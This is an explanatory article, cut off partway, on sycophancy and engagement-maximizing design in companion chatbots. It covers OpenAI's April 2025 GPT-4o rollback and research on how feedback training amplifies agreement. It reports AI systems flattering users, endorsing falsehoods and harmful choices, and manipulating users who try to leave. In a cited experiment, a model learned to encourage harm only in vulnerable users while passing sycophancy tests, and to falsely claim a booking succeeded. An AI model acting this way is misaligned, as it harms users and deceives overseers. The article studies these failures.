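# Sycophancy and engagement-maximizing design in the debate over companion chatbots

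## What went wrong with ChatGPT in April 2025?

A companion chatbot is a chatbot that can sustain a personal relationship with a user over many conversations, whether or not it is sold for that purpose. Replika, an app whose use boomed during the pandemic, is an early example of one sold as a friend or romantic partner. Critics argue that the harms come from how companies build these chatbots. They object to sycophancy, which means agreeing with, praising or validating a user when the facts or the user's interests call for correction or restraint. They also object to engagement-maximizing design, which means choosing a chatbot's training, personality or features to increase how much and how often people use it, measured for example by daily returns, session length or number of messages.

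Much of this debate concerns ChatGPT, which OpenAI presents as a general assistant but many people treat as a companion. In the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, which is about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users.

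### The update and the rollback

In early 2025, ChatGPT's default model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI had launched in May 2024 and updated several times since. OpenAI began rolling out another update on April 24 and finished the next day. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced on X that it improved "both intelligence and personality."

Users complained almost at once about the flattery, and some began baiting the model into ridiculous answers. To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report from February 2026, gives the example of a user who asked whether they were among the smartest, kindest and most moral people who ever lived. ChatGPT answered that "you might actually be closer to that than you realize." Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a more serious case, in which a user wrote that they had stopped taking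 medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. The reply began, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." Users picked these examples because they were shocking, so they are poor evidence of how often the model answered this way, and OpenAI has not given a rate in its accounts of the episode.

OpenAI's first fix, late on Sunday, April 27, was to change the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. The developer Simon Willison (2025) found that the old prompt included an instruction to try to match the user's vibe, while the new one called for honesty and for avoiding "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery." An OpenAI model designer had publicly blamed the system prompt, but Willison accepted OpenAI's later confirmation that the "vibe" line was not the cause and that the new prompt was a stopgap. On Monday, April 28,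 the company began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, a process that took about 24 hours.

### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI published two accounts within days. In the shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It published the more detailed account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on May 2.

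To update a model, OpenAI starts with one that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it further on examples of ideal responses. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, each response receives scores called reward signals, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI combines several reward signals, covering such things as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape how the finished model behaves.

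The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One of them added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check." It said the thumbs data probably amplified the shift, since users sometimes favor agreeable answers.

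A toy calculation shows how changes that are harmless one at a time can do this. Suppose the primary signal favors a candid answer over a flattering one by 2 points, and each of three changes moves the balance 1 point toward flattery. With any single change the candid answer still wins. With all three, the flattering answer wins by 1 point, and training then pushes the model toward it again and again. (The numbers are invented; OpenAI has not published the real weights.)

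The role of memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on a user's past conversations, is less certain. OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

Before launching the update, OpenAI ran automated evaluations of skills such as math and coding, safety tests aimed mostly at malicious users, and hands-on "vibe checks" by experienced staff. It also ran a small A/B test, which gave some users the new version and compared their behavior with that of other users. None of these tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for model behavior already discouraged it and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The automated evaluations and the A/B test looked good, but some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because of the positive signals from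 users, and later called this "the wrong call." Willison, who likened the postmortem to a good report on a service outage, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was favoring the metrics over the testers' judgment.

Across the two posts, OpenAI promised to:

- treat problems of behavior and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results look good
- add sycophancy tests to the deployment process and improve its other evaluations
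- give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try an early "alpha" version
- announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations
- give long-term user satisfaction heavy weight in its use of feedback
- offer users a choice of default personalities

### A measurement error or a commercial choice

The Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, published in November 2025, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some speaking with the company's approval and others anonymously. According to the investigation, engineers built many candidates for the April update and narrowed them to a handful that did best on intelligence and safety evaluations. A version known internally as HH stood out in A/B tests. Four employees said users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily. By then, the rate of daily and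 weekly returns had become an important measure for the product team under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT.

Model Behavior, the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone, objected. A member of the team said HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language, and three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. In its postmortem, however, OpenAI wrote that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers worried more about tone and style. If the Times account is right, at least some of the people who thought the model felt off had already identified the problem as sycophancy.

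The investigation also discusses daily return rates, whereas OpenAI's postmortem mentioned only "usage patterns" among the things the company looks at in A/B tests. Neither account describes OpenAI using return rates as a reward signal. OpenAI trained on the thumbs data and considered the return rate later, when choosing among finished candidates. But a company that keeps picking the candidate with the best return rate will still drift toward models that bring people back, even if it never trains a model on that number.

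OpenAI acknowledges that it tracks whether users return. Its spokesperson told the Times that the aim is "healthy engagement" and that returning users show ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to." OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) had set out the same policy that August. It says that the company does not measure success by time spent or clicks, that less time in the product is often a sign it worked, and that the company does look at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. OpenAI also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. This policy is meaningfully different from measuring success by time spent, and a tool that nobody returns to is probably not much use. But HH is an awkward case for the policy, because it brought more people back each day and OpenAI had to withdraw it for flattering them.

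The failure could have been a measurement error or a commercial choice. If it was a measurement error, OpenAI wanted a helpful model but misread its test results. People judged answers one at a time, and praise that is pleasant once may grate, or do harm, over weeks. This would explain why HH did well in testing and badly in public, and why OpenAI withdrew it within days. It also fits the teams' finding, after they examined HH, that they had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked.

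The commercial reading also explains why OpenAI had tracked usage closely since early 2023 but had no launch test for sycophancy, though its competitor Anthropic had built an evaluation for it in 2022. When the numbers and the testers disagreed, OpenAI followed the numbers. In October 2025, after OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o with a less validating default model, Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition, told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Lawyers suing OpenAI go further. In *TJLP Statement on OpenAI Retiring Dangerous ChatGPT 4o Model* (2026), the director of the Tech Justice Law Project alleged that the company knew from the start that GPT-4o was particularly dangerous.

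The failure seems to have been partly an accident and partly a result of what OpenAI chose to measure. OpenAI probably did not intend to release a flattering model, and a product that users mock on social media is bad for business. But it had chosen to measure approval and return visits, and what a company fails to notice depends on what it measures. We still don't know how much the return rate counted in the final decision. Georgetown Law listed the approval process and the thresholds for release among its open questions in July 2025, and the Times account answers them only in part.

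The rollback did not cure ChatGPT's sycophancy. The version that OpenAI restored, called GG internally, dated from late March, and Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have meant losing gains in math, science and coding. That was a product decision, but not one about engagement. Training may explain how the model became sycophantic. In the Journal report reprinted by To Vima, people involved in training said OpenAI had used millions of users' side-by-side comparisons of answers to train updates to GPT-4o. User approval was already shaping the model before April, so HH looks like an extreme case of an existing tendency.

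### What became of GPT-4o and of the promises

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Users protested that the new model was colder, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In late September users noticed that a different model was answering when they raised emotional or sensitive subjects with GPT-4o. Turley defended the switch as a safety measure. In October Altman said that some users "really love" GPT-4o and that it was also harming some users.

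On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It explained that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that newer models had controls for warmth and enthusiasm. People briefed on the decision told the Journal that OpenAI was also removing the model because it had found the potential for harm difficult to contain, a reason the announcement omitted. By then a California judge had consolidated 13 lawsuits against the company.

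Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, put the 0.1% share at about 100,000 people, while the Journal thought it could be hundreds of thousands. Campaigners objected that the 0.1% figure understated demand, because free users could not select GPT-4o and paying users had to keep switching back to it. One subscriber, Brandon Estrella, told the Journal that the model had talked him out of a suicide attempt, and he called its removal "evil."

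The campaign continued long after the retirement. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a chronology by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), describes a vigil on February 28 at which about thirty people brought hundreds of paper cranes to OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters. By October 11 the main petition had 23,930 signatures. The campaign's demands had shrunk from restoring the model, to publishing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), to just a promise not to delete them. OpenAI had not responded. Software developers can still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's paid programming interface, but OpenAI is scheduled to shut down the remaining general-purpose versions on January 14, 2027.

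Critics and supporters draw opposite conclusions from this loyalty. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* relays the argument that the movement to keep GPT-4o was itself evidence of the problem, since the model had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its removal. That resistance isn't enough to prove the point, because people also fight to keep products that are good for them. The protests do show that pressure for a warmer, more validating chatbot comes partly from users, and OpenAI has said that user feedback directly shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

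OpenAI has kept the promises that outsiders can most easily check. Users can choose a personality, and the company's *Model release notes* carry dated entries on changes to ChatGPT's models. Its next default model, GPT-5, was less validating. It is much harder to check whether sycophancy can now block a launch and how much weight thumbs data gets in training. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it had changed how it uses feedback, but days earlier Georgetown Law had found that the company had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for independent verification.

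A December 2025 memo is in tension with the promise to rely less on short-term approval. As Google gained ground, Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals." Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) explained in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* that these signals include users' one-click feedback, the kind of data that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic and had also significantly raised its daily use. They reported that Altman believed the company had dealt with the worst of the side effects.

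## Does training on human feedback make chatbots sycophantic?

Training on human feedback means adjusting a model so that it gives more of the answers people rate highly. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Companies have shaped chatbots using the preferences of paid raters, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and signs of retention, such as whether users keep talking and come back. Most of the research concerns paid raters, while most complaints about companion chatbots concern clicks and retention.

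### The argument from approval

AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, described the problem before ChatGPT existed. In *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) compared training a powerful model to an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. The child can judge applicants only by what they do. A "saint" who wants to help would do well in the trial, but so would a "sycophant" who does whatever pleases the child in the short term. Training likewise rewards behavior that evaluators approve of without revealing what produced it. When evaluators approve of something that is bad for them, the sycophant earns more reward than the saint. Cotra's example is a financial adviser model that puts customers into Ponzi schemes because the returns look great.

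This shows that training can reward approval-seeking, but not that it usually produces models that seek approval. Cotra was mainly worried about much more capable systems, and noted that optimists expect training to produce honest models fairly easily.

In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues showed that language models tended to agree with users' stated views, and suggested that flaws in human preferences were to blame. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), a study mostly by Anthropic staff, Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on more natural tasks. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Suggesting a wrong answer, even tentatively, cut accuracy by up to 27%. All five assistants had been trained on human feedback,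 so these tests could not show whether the feedback caused the sycophancy.

OpenAI revived the argument in 2025 when it disclosed that it had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users in training GPT-4o. In *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) wrote that using thumbs or A/B tests as feedback would push sycophancy "up to an absurd level." He added that a model rewarded enough for flattery might develop a general drive toward it that is very hard to remove. He also quoted Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the company's best-known paper on RLHF, as saying that using thumbs-up data at all is risky. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, asked what tests for sycophancy would have shown if OpenAI had run them.

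### How training amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when the argument holds. In RLHF, a company first trains a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers raters will prefer. It then trains the chatbot to score well on the reward model without moving too far from its original behavior. In the ideal case, this multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that depends on its reward:

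new probability = old probability × exp(β × reward) ÷ Z

Here β is how hard training pushes toward high rewards, and Z rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and before RLHF the model agrees 30% of the time and corrects the user 70% of the time. If the reward model scores agreement one unit higher than correction, then at β = 1 the weight of agreement grows by a factor of about 2.72, from 0.30 to 0.82, while the weight of correction stays at 0.70. The model then agrees 0.82 ÷ 1.52 = 54% of the time. At β = 2 the factor is 7.39 and the rate reaches 76%. If correction scores one unit higher instead, agreement falls to 14% at β = 1. So RLHF can make a model more or less sycophantic, depending on which answer the reward model scores higher.

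A model that almost never agrees with a given falsehood also has little agreement to amplify. If it agrees 1% of the time, the same one-unit advantage at β = 1 raises that rate to only 2.7%.

Average scores can be a misleading guide to the effects of heavy training, because the exponential gives great weight to a few very high scores. Suppose every correction scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth, an especially charming one, scores 5. Corrections score better on average, and the share of answers that agree falls slightly at β = 0.1, from 30% to 29%. At β = 1, however, it rises to 71%. A company that checked only the average reward, or only a lightly trained version, would wrongly expect heavier training to reduce agreement.

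The rewards come from people's choices between pairs of answers. Under the usual statistical model, a one-unit reward advantage for the agreeing answer means raters pick it over the correction 73% of the time. Shapira and colleagues therefore trace the problem to raters who favor agreement when the user is wrong.

To see how common this is, they took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. They then had a model write N answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward, a method called best-of-N. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward model favored agreement and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.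 A model was also more sycophantic after full RLHF than before it.

Shapira and colleagues propose an agreement penalty, which subtracts points from any answer that endorses a false belief. The penalty is just large enough to stop training from increasing agreement. In the example above, it would be one unit, and the model would go back to agreeing 30% of the time. They prove that this is the smallest change to ordinary RLHF that prevents the increase, but they did not train a model with it. Earlier researchers had reduced sycophancy with a similar penalty under best-of-N. The agreement penalty needs a detector that can recognize agreement, including implied agreement, and a model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. It also would not remove sycophancy that existed before RLHF.

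### What raters prefer

Sharma and colleagues examined 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, then used a statistical model to predict the crowdworkers' choices from those features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors that an answer would be chosen. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and the crowdworkers also favored truthful answers.

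When Sharma and colleagues optimized for preferences of this kind, using the reward model behind Claude 2 to select answers and to train a model, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. Best-of-N sampling, which picks the answer that the reward model scores highest out of several, produced more truthful answers when the reward model's prompt included a user explicitly asking for the truth. This suggests that the ordinary version scored some agreeable answers above more truthful ones.

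Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, are more skeptical that raters are to blame. They did the work at Meta, which has a stake in the answer because it has its own chatbots, though they have published their code. Their main improvement on earlier work is to separate warranted agreement from inappropriate agreement, where the chatbot endorses something it should have corrected or qualified. An AI grader made these judgments and matched human labels about 92% of the time.

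They applied the grader to three datasets of human choices. The table gives, in percentage points, the chance that the preferred answer was the more agreeable one minus the chance that it was the less agreeable one.

| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
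| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public site for comparing models | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall gaps are small, and in all three datasets the most common result was a tie. Much of the preference for agreement appears in cases where the user was right. This counts against the simple explanation that raters like flattery and models learn it from them. But the Chatbot Arena gap for invalid moral claims is large, and people bring claims of this sort to companions, such as a one-sided account of a quarrel. In that dataset, the preference for agreement was also about twice as strong when the stakes were high as when they were low.

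A weak preference can still matter, because training can amplify it. If raters choose agreement over correction only 55% of the time, the reward gap is about 0.2. In the earlier example, agreement would rise from 30% to 34% at β = 1, but to 76% at β = 10. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained no models on the three datasets, so they can't rule out such amplification. They also point out that a model rewarded for agreeing with users who are right may learn to agree with users in general.

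The findings on raters conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. Sharma and colleagues found that agreement was one of the stronger influences on raters, but all the influences were weak. The Meta researchers found a preference for agreement that was weak overall but strong in some cases, and Shapira and colleagues found that reward models favored agreement on a large minority of prompts. The researchers mainly disagree about how much of the sycophancy in finished chatbots comes from these cases. Settling this would require training otherwise identical models on preference data with and without them.

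Replacing human raters with AI judges does not automatically make training safer, although Shapira and colleagues see it as a promising way to avoid raters' biases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and empathy. The request did not mention sycophancy, but the AI's instructions for "social harmony" were to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." The researchers then trained a small Llama model using 20 such sets of instructions, and using 20 that favored the opposite values. After 1,000 steps, the models agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time with the original values and 36.9% with the opposite ones, compared with 37.9% under a neutral judge. The 2.95-point difference between the two sets is modest, but it had grown steadily during training. The researchers had picked values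 likely to cause trouble. When they used 20 randomly chosen values instead, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

### Training on users' clicks

A user who clicks thumbs-up is rating an answer to their own question, and may hold the mistaken belief that the answer should have corrected. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that RLHF produces more sycophancy when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer, but they have not tested this. The high Chatbot Arena figure fits the conjecture, since voters there usually judge answers to their own questions. That figure also comes from side-by-side comparisons, the kind of data OpenAI reportedly used to train updates to GPT-4o. The low HH-RLHF figure fits less well, because the crowdworkers who rated those answers also wrote the prompts.

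Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran the most direct experiment on training with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They used a safety-trained Llama model with 8 billion parameters and had other AI models play its users. In each round, the simulated users rated the model's answers, and the researchers trained it to make highly rated answers more likely. In one scenario, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rated it highly if it supported them. Within a few rounds, the model went from giving sensible advice to encouraging drug use, theft and violence. In another scenario, a booking tool failed, and the model learned to tell users that it had made the booking.

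The researchers then made only some of the therapy users susceptible, describing these users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and the rest as independent. With just 2% of users susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so because giving each group what it rewards earns the highest total score. The result held even when the descriptions did not call the susceptible users gullible. Using paid raters offers some protection, because a model usually knows nothing about the rater and can exploit only weaknesses that raters share.

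The model that targeted 2% of users scored about the same as the original on the sycophancy tests from Sharma and colleagues, so these ordinary tests missed the problem. This partly answers Adler's question. A test for sycophancy would probably have caught the April version of GPT-4o, because its flattery was so widespread. But a chatbot that misbehaves only with a few vulnerable users could pass the kind of test that OpenAI has since promised to run.

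The remedies Williams and colleagues tried worked only partly. Mixing in standard safety data did little, even when it made up to 75% of the training material, though it improved the model's test scores. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better but sometimes backfired. In the booking scenario, the model stopped lying and instead learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking if they were sure about New York in this weather.

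The experiments used only simulated users, whom the researchers instructed to reward bad answers. The results therefore show how training on such feedback affects a model, not how often real people give it. Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority of exploitable users is enough to cause the problem, which seems right for the therapy scenario. In the other scenarios, they assumed that all users were exploitable, and they call one of those scenarios unrealistic. ChatGPT's training also did not rely only on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The study gives good reason to distrust those ratings, but it does not show how much damage they did to ChatGPT.

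### Optimizing for retention

Chai Research runs an app where people talk to chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters. Its researchers Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* that the critical property to optimize in a social chatbot is how engaging and entertaining it is.

Researchers trained a reward model on users' behavior instead of their opinions. A chatbot's message counted as good if the user kept talking and did not ask for a different reply. For each turn, the chatbot wrote four candidate replies, and the reward model picked which one to send. The researchers did not train the chatbot itself on these scores, though they planned to. In a 30-day A/B test on new users, the reward model raised the share still using the app on day 30 by 30.3% relative to the version without it.

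The test also measured conversation length and retention separately. A reward model that predicted only whether the conversation would continue made conversations 23.6% longer and raised retention by 12.1%. One that predicted only whether the user would reject the reply made conversations 3.6% longer but raised retention by 24.7%. A company that doesn't optimize for time spent can therefore still be optimizing for return visits.

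Irvine and colleagues did not measure sycophancy, and their users may have returned because the replies were livelier or made more sense. If agreeable replies do bring people back, sending the highest-scoring of four candidate replies would be enough to amplify them. For example, if 30% of candidates agreed with the user and always outscored the rest, the chatbot would send an agreeing reply whenever at least one of the four agreed, which is 1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 76% of the time. Evidence that agreeable replies do score higher on retention is still missing. The best public clue comes from a single model, HH, the GPT-4o candidate that did well on users' daily returns and turned out to be sycophantic.

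### Personalization

Personalization can also make a chatbot more sycophantic after its training is over. The model is given a user's profile, memories or past conversations so that it adapts its answers to that user, and companion chatbots need this information to remember their users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Opus but not the newest ones, on 3,298 messages written from the point of view of invented users to invite inappropriate agreement. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 points. All 14 models got worse, by between 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

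The profile's content mattered, since someone else's profile made little difference. A long conversation about science and math slightly reduced inappropriate agreement. A long personal conversation raised it by about 2 points even when the conversation was with a different user, so a chatty, personal context seems to have some effect of its own. The profile's effect shrank when a long conversation separated it from the message. Because the users were synthetic and the messages were designed to tempt the models, the 7-point figure is a poor guide to how often this happens in everyday use. The result does suggest that developers could reduce sycophancy without retraining by withholding the profile when a question calls for a straight answer.

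The differences between models were much larger than the effect of personalization. With no profile, rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. Some of that spread may come from the text models learn from before any feedback, a possibility Williams and colleagues also leave open. But as far as is publicly known, the developers of these models all use some form of preference training, and some of the models showed very little sycophancy on this test. Training on feedback pushes models toward agreement, but developers can counteract this, and they decide how much effort to put into it.

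## Do sycophancy and engagement-driven design cause the harms?

Critics blame sycophancy and engagement-maximizing design for four main harms: worse judgment about other people, dependence on the chatbot, delusions, and self-harm. The evidence is weaker for the more severe harms. Researchers can randomly assign people to a flattering chatbot and then ask how they feel about a quarrel. They can't ethically try to make anyone delusional or suicidal, so for those harms they rely mostly on case reports and chat logs.

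### Judgment about other people

The best-known experiments are in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., *Science*, March 2026). The researchers first tested 11 leading models, which affirmed what a user had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

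The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. Those who got a sycophantic version rated themselves about 1 point more "in the right" on a 7-point scale than the other group did, a 25% increase. They were also about half a point less willing to apologize or repair the relationship in other ways, a 10% decrease. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply.

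These are changes in what people said they would do, and the researchers did not check whether anyone apologized. In the imagined disputes, the flattering reply was also compared with one that told participants they were in the wrong. The gap could have opened because flattery made one group more stubborn or because criticism made the other less so.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, instead compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one, which offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. In their study of 1,099 people, those who discussed a conflict once with the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more than those who used the neutral one, and they were no worse at taking the other person's perspective. The *Science* study measured different things, so these results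 don't contradict it. But they suggest that much of the harm may come from a lack of pushback rather than from praise. If so, stopping the flattery would fix only part of the problem.

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran the longest trial so far that varied sycophancy itself. Over three weeks, 1,364 US adults either had 12 conversations about personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or used no chatbot for the study. The sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with real-life social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 in the neutral group, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. This puts the average member of the sycophantic group at about the 42nd percentile of the neutral group. The sycophantic group did not spend less time with other people, and their mood was no different.

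Only one of the four primary outcomes specified in advance changed. The sycophantic group became nearly as inclined to ask the chatbot for advice as close friends and family. They did not feel less understood by other people, less intellectually humble or more superior to the average person. The conversations covered topics where uncritical support could do damage, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, so everyday use may have smaller effects. On the other hand, the chatbot had no memory of earlier conversations, and three weeks is short compared with how long people keep a companion.

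People liked the sycophantic versions in both sets of experiments. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles without labels, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, mostly because they felt it understood them, not because its advice was more useful. Participants in the *Science* study trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the feature that causes harm also "drives engagement." That goes a little beyond their data, since they measured whether participants said they would return, not whether they did.

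### Dependence and loneliness

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) looked for people who wanted a chatbot more while enjoying it less, a pattern familiar from addiction research. They looked for this pattern because liking a chatbot, or even missing it, is not necessarily a harm. They had 2,028 UK adults talk to a Llama model for 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to strongly relationship-seeking. The relationship-seeking versions joked, simulated emotions, claimed to have lived experience and showed interest in the user.

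In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet the relationship-seeking versions left people about 6 points sadder when conversations ended and raised their wish for future AI companionship by about as much. The researchers estimated that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more would show the pattern of growing desire and declining enjoyment. That difference, about 4 percentage points, is in a statistical profile rather than diagnosed addiction. The relationship-avoiding versions were also colder than most commercial chatbots.

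After a month, the relationship-seeking versions had no discernible effect on emotional health or on loneliness and social connection. This complicates both sides' arguments, because the chatbots increased attachment without making people measurably worse off or giving them any lasting benefit. A moderate level of relationship-seeking produced the strongest attachment, while the most extreme version put people off. A company that tuned a chatbot's personality to raise engagement would probably end up near that moderate level, and Kirk and colleagues found that models released in 2025 were already about halfway from the unmodified Llama model to that level.

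An earlier trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, often cited in this debate as evidence that heavy use makes people lonely, does not establish that use caused the loneliness. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. People who spent more time with it ended the study lonelier, less sociable and more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But the researchers randomly assigned only the topic of conversation and whether people used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. Participants chose how long to use it, so a bad month could have caused both the loneliness and the extra use. The trial also had no group without a chatbot.

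The randomized part of the trial gives critics less support, because the more engaging design did not straightforwardly produce worse outcomes. The engaging voice raised use to 6.2 minutes a day, from 4.4 with text. Yet at equal amounts of use, people who had the voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than those who typed. Adjusting for use weakens this comparison, though, because the voice itself affected how long people talked.

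Loneliness also leads people to companions. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 adult users of Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters, and analyzed chats donated by 237 of them. People with smaller social networks were more likely to use the app mainly for companionship, and those who did had lower well-being. The link was stronger among people who confided more in their chatbots. Stanford HAI announced the study's publication in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026 under the headline *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*. But a survey at one point in time can't show that companions worsened anything, because people who already felt worse may have confided more.

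In Stanford University's account of the research (2026), Zhang and Zhao suspected that the chatbots' engagement-driven design and inability to confide in return were partly responsible. The survey did not compare designs, so this is still a hypothesis. Heavier overall use of the app also went with higher well-being, the opposite of what one would expect if engagement were harmful in itself.

Randomly assigning people to give up AI avoids the bias that arises when people choose how much to use it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), 306 people gave it up for two weeks while 319 controls gave it up for one day. Loneliness fell slightly more in the two-week group. That group also reported more social interactions each day, and this gap widened over the two weeks. This is some of the best evidence that AI use can displace human contact. But participants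 gave up AI for every purpose, including work, so the trial can't show whether sycophancy, engagement features or time spent was responsible. They also knew which group they were in, which may have encouraged some to go out more.

### Tactics that keep people talking

Some companion apps reply manipulatively when users try to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oguz-Uguralp and Kaan-Uguralp (2025) had a GPT model play users of six apps, including Character.AI, Talkie and PolyBuzz. After four exchanges, the simulated user sent a natural goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now." The researchers collected 200 replies to these goodbyes from each app and sorted the manipulative ones into six types. Some implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, some pressed the user with questions, and some carried on as if the user had never said goodbye.

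This is clearer evidence of engagement-driven behavior than a flattering answer, because a reply that ignores a goodbye has little use except to prolong the conversation. It doesn't prove that a company wanted the behavior, since a model playing a clingy character could produce it unprompted. The test also used simulated users, so it shows how the apps behave but not how they affect people. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, Fang and colleagues found that the engaging voice ignored users' boundaries in about 14% of its messages, compared with 3% for text, without the worse outcomes one might expect. But four weeks with mostly healthy adults may not be enough to reveal harm.

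### Delusions and self-harm

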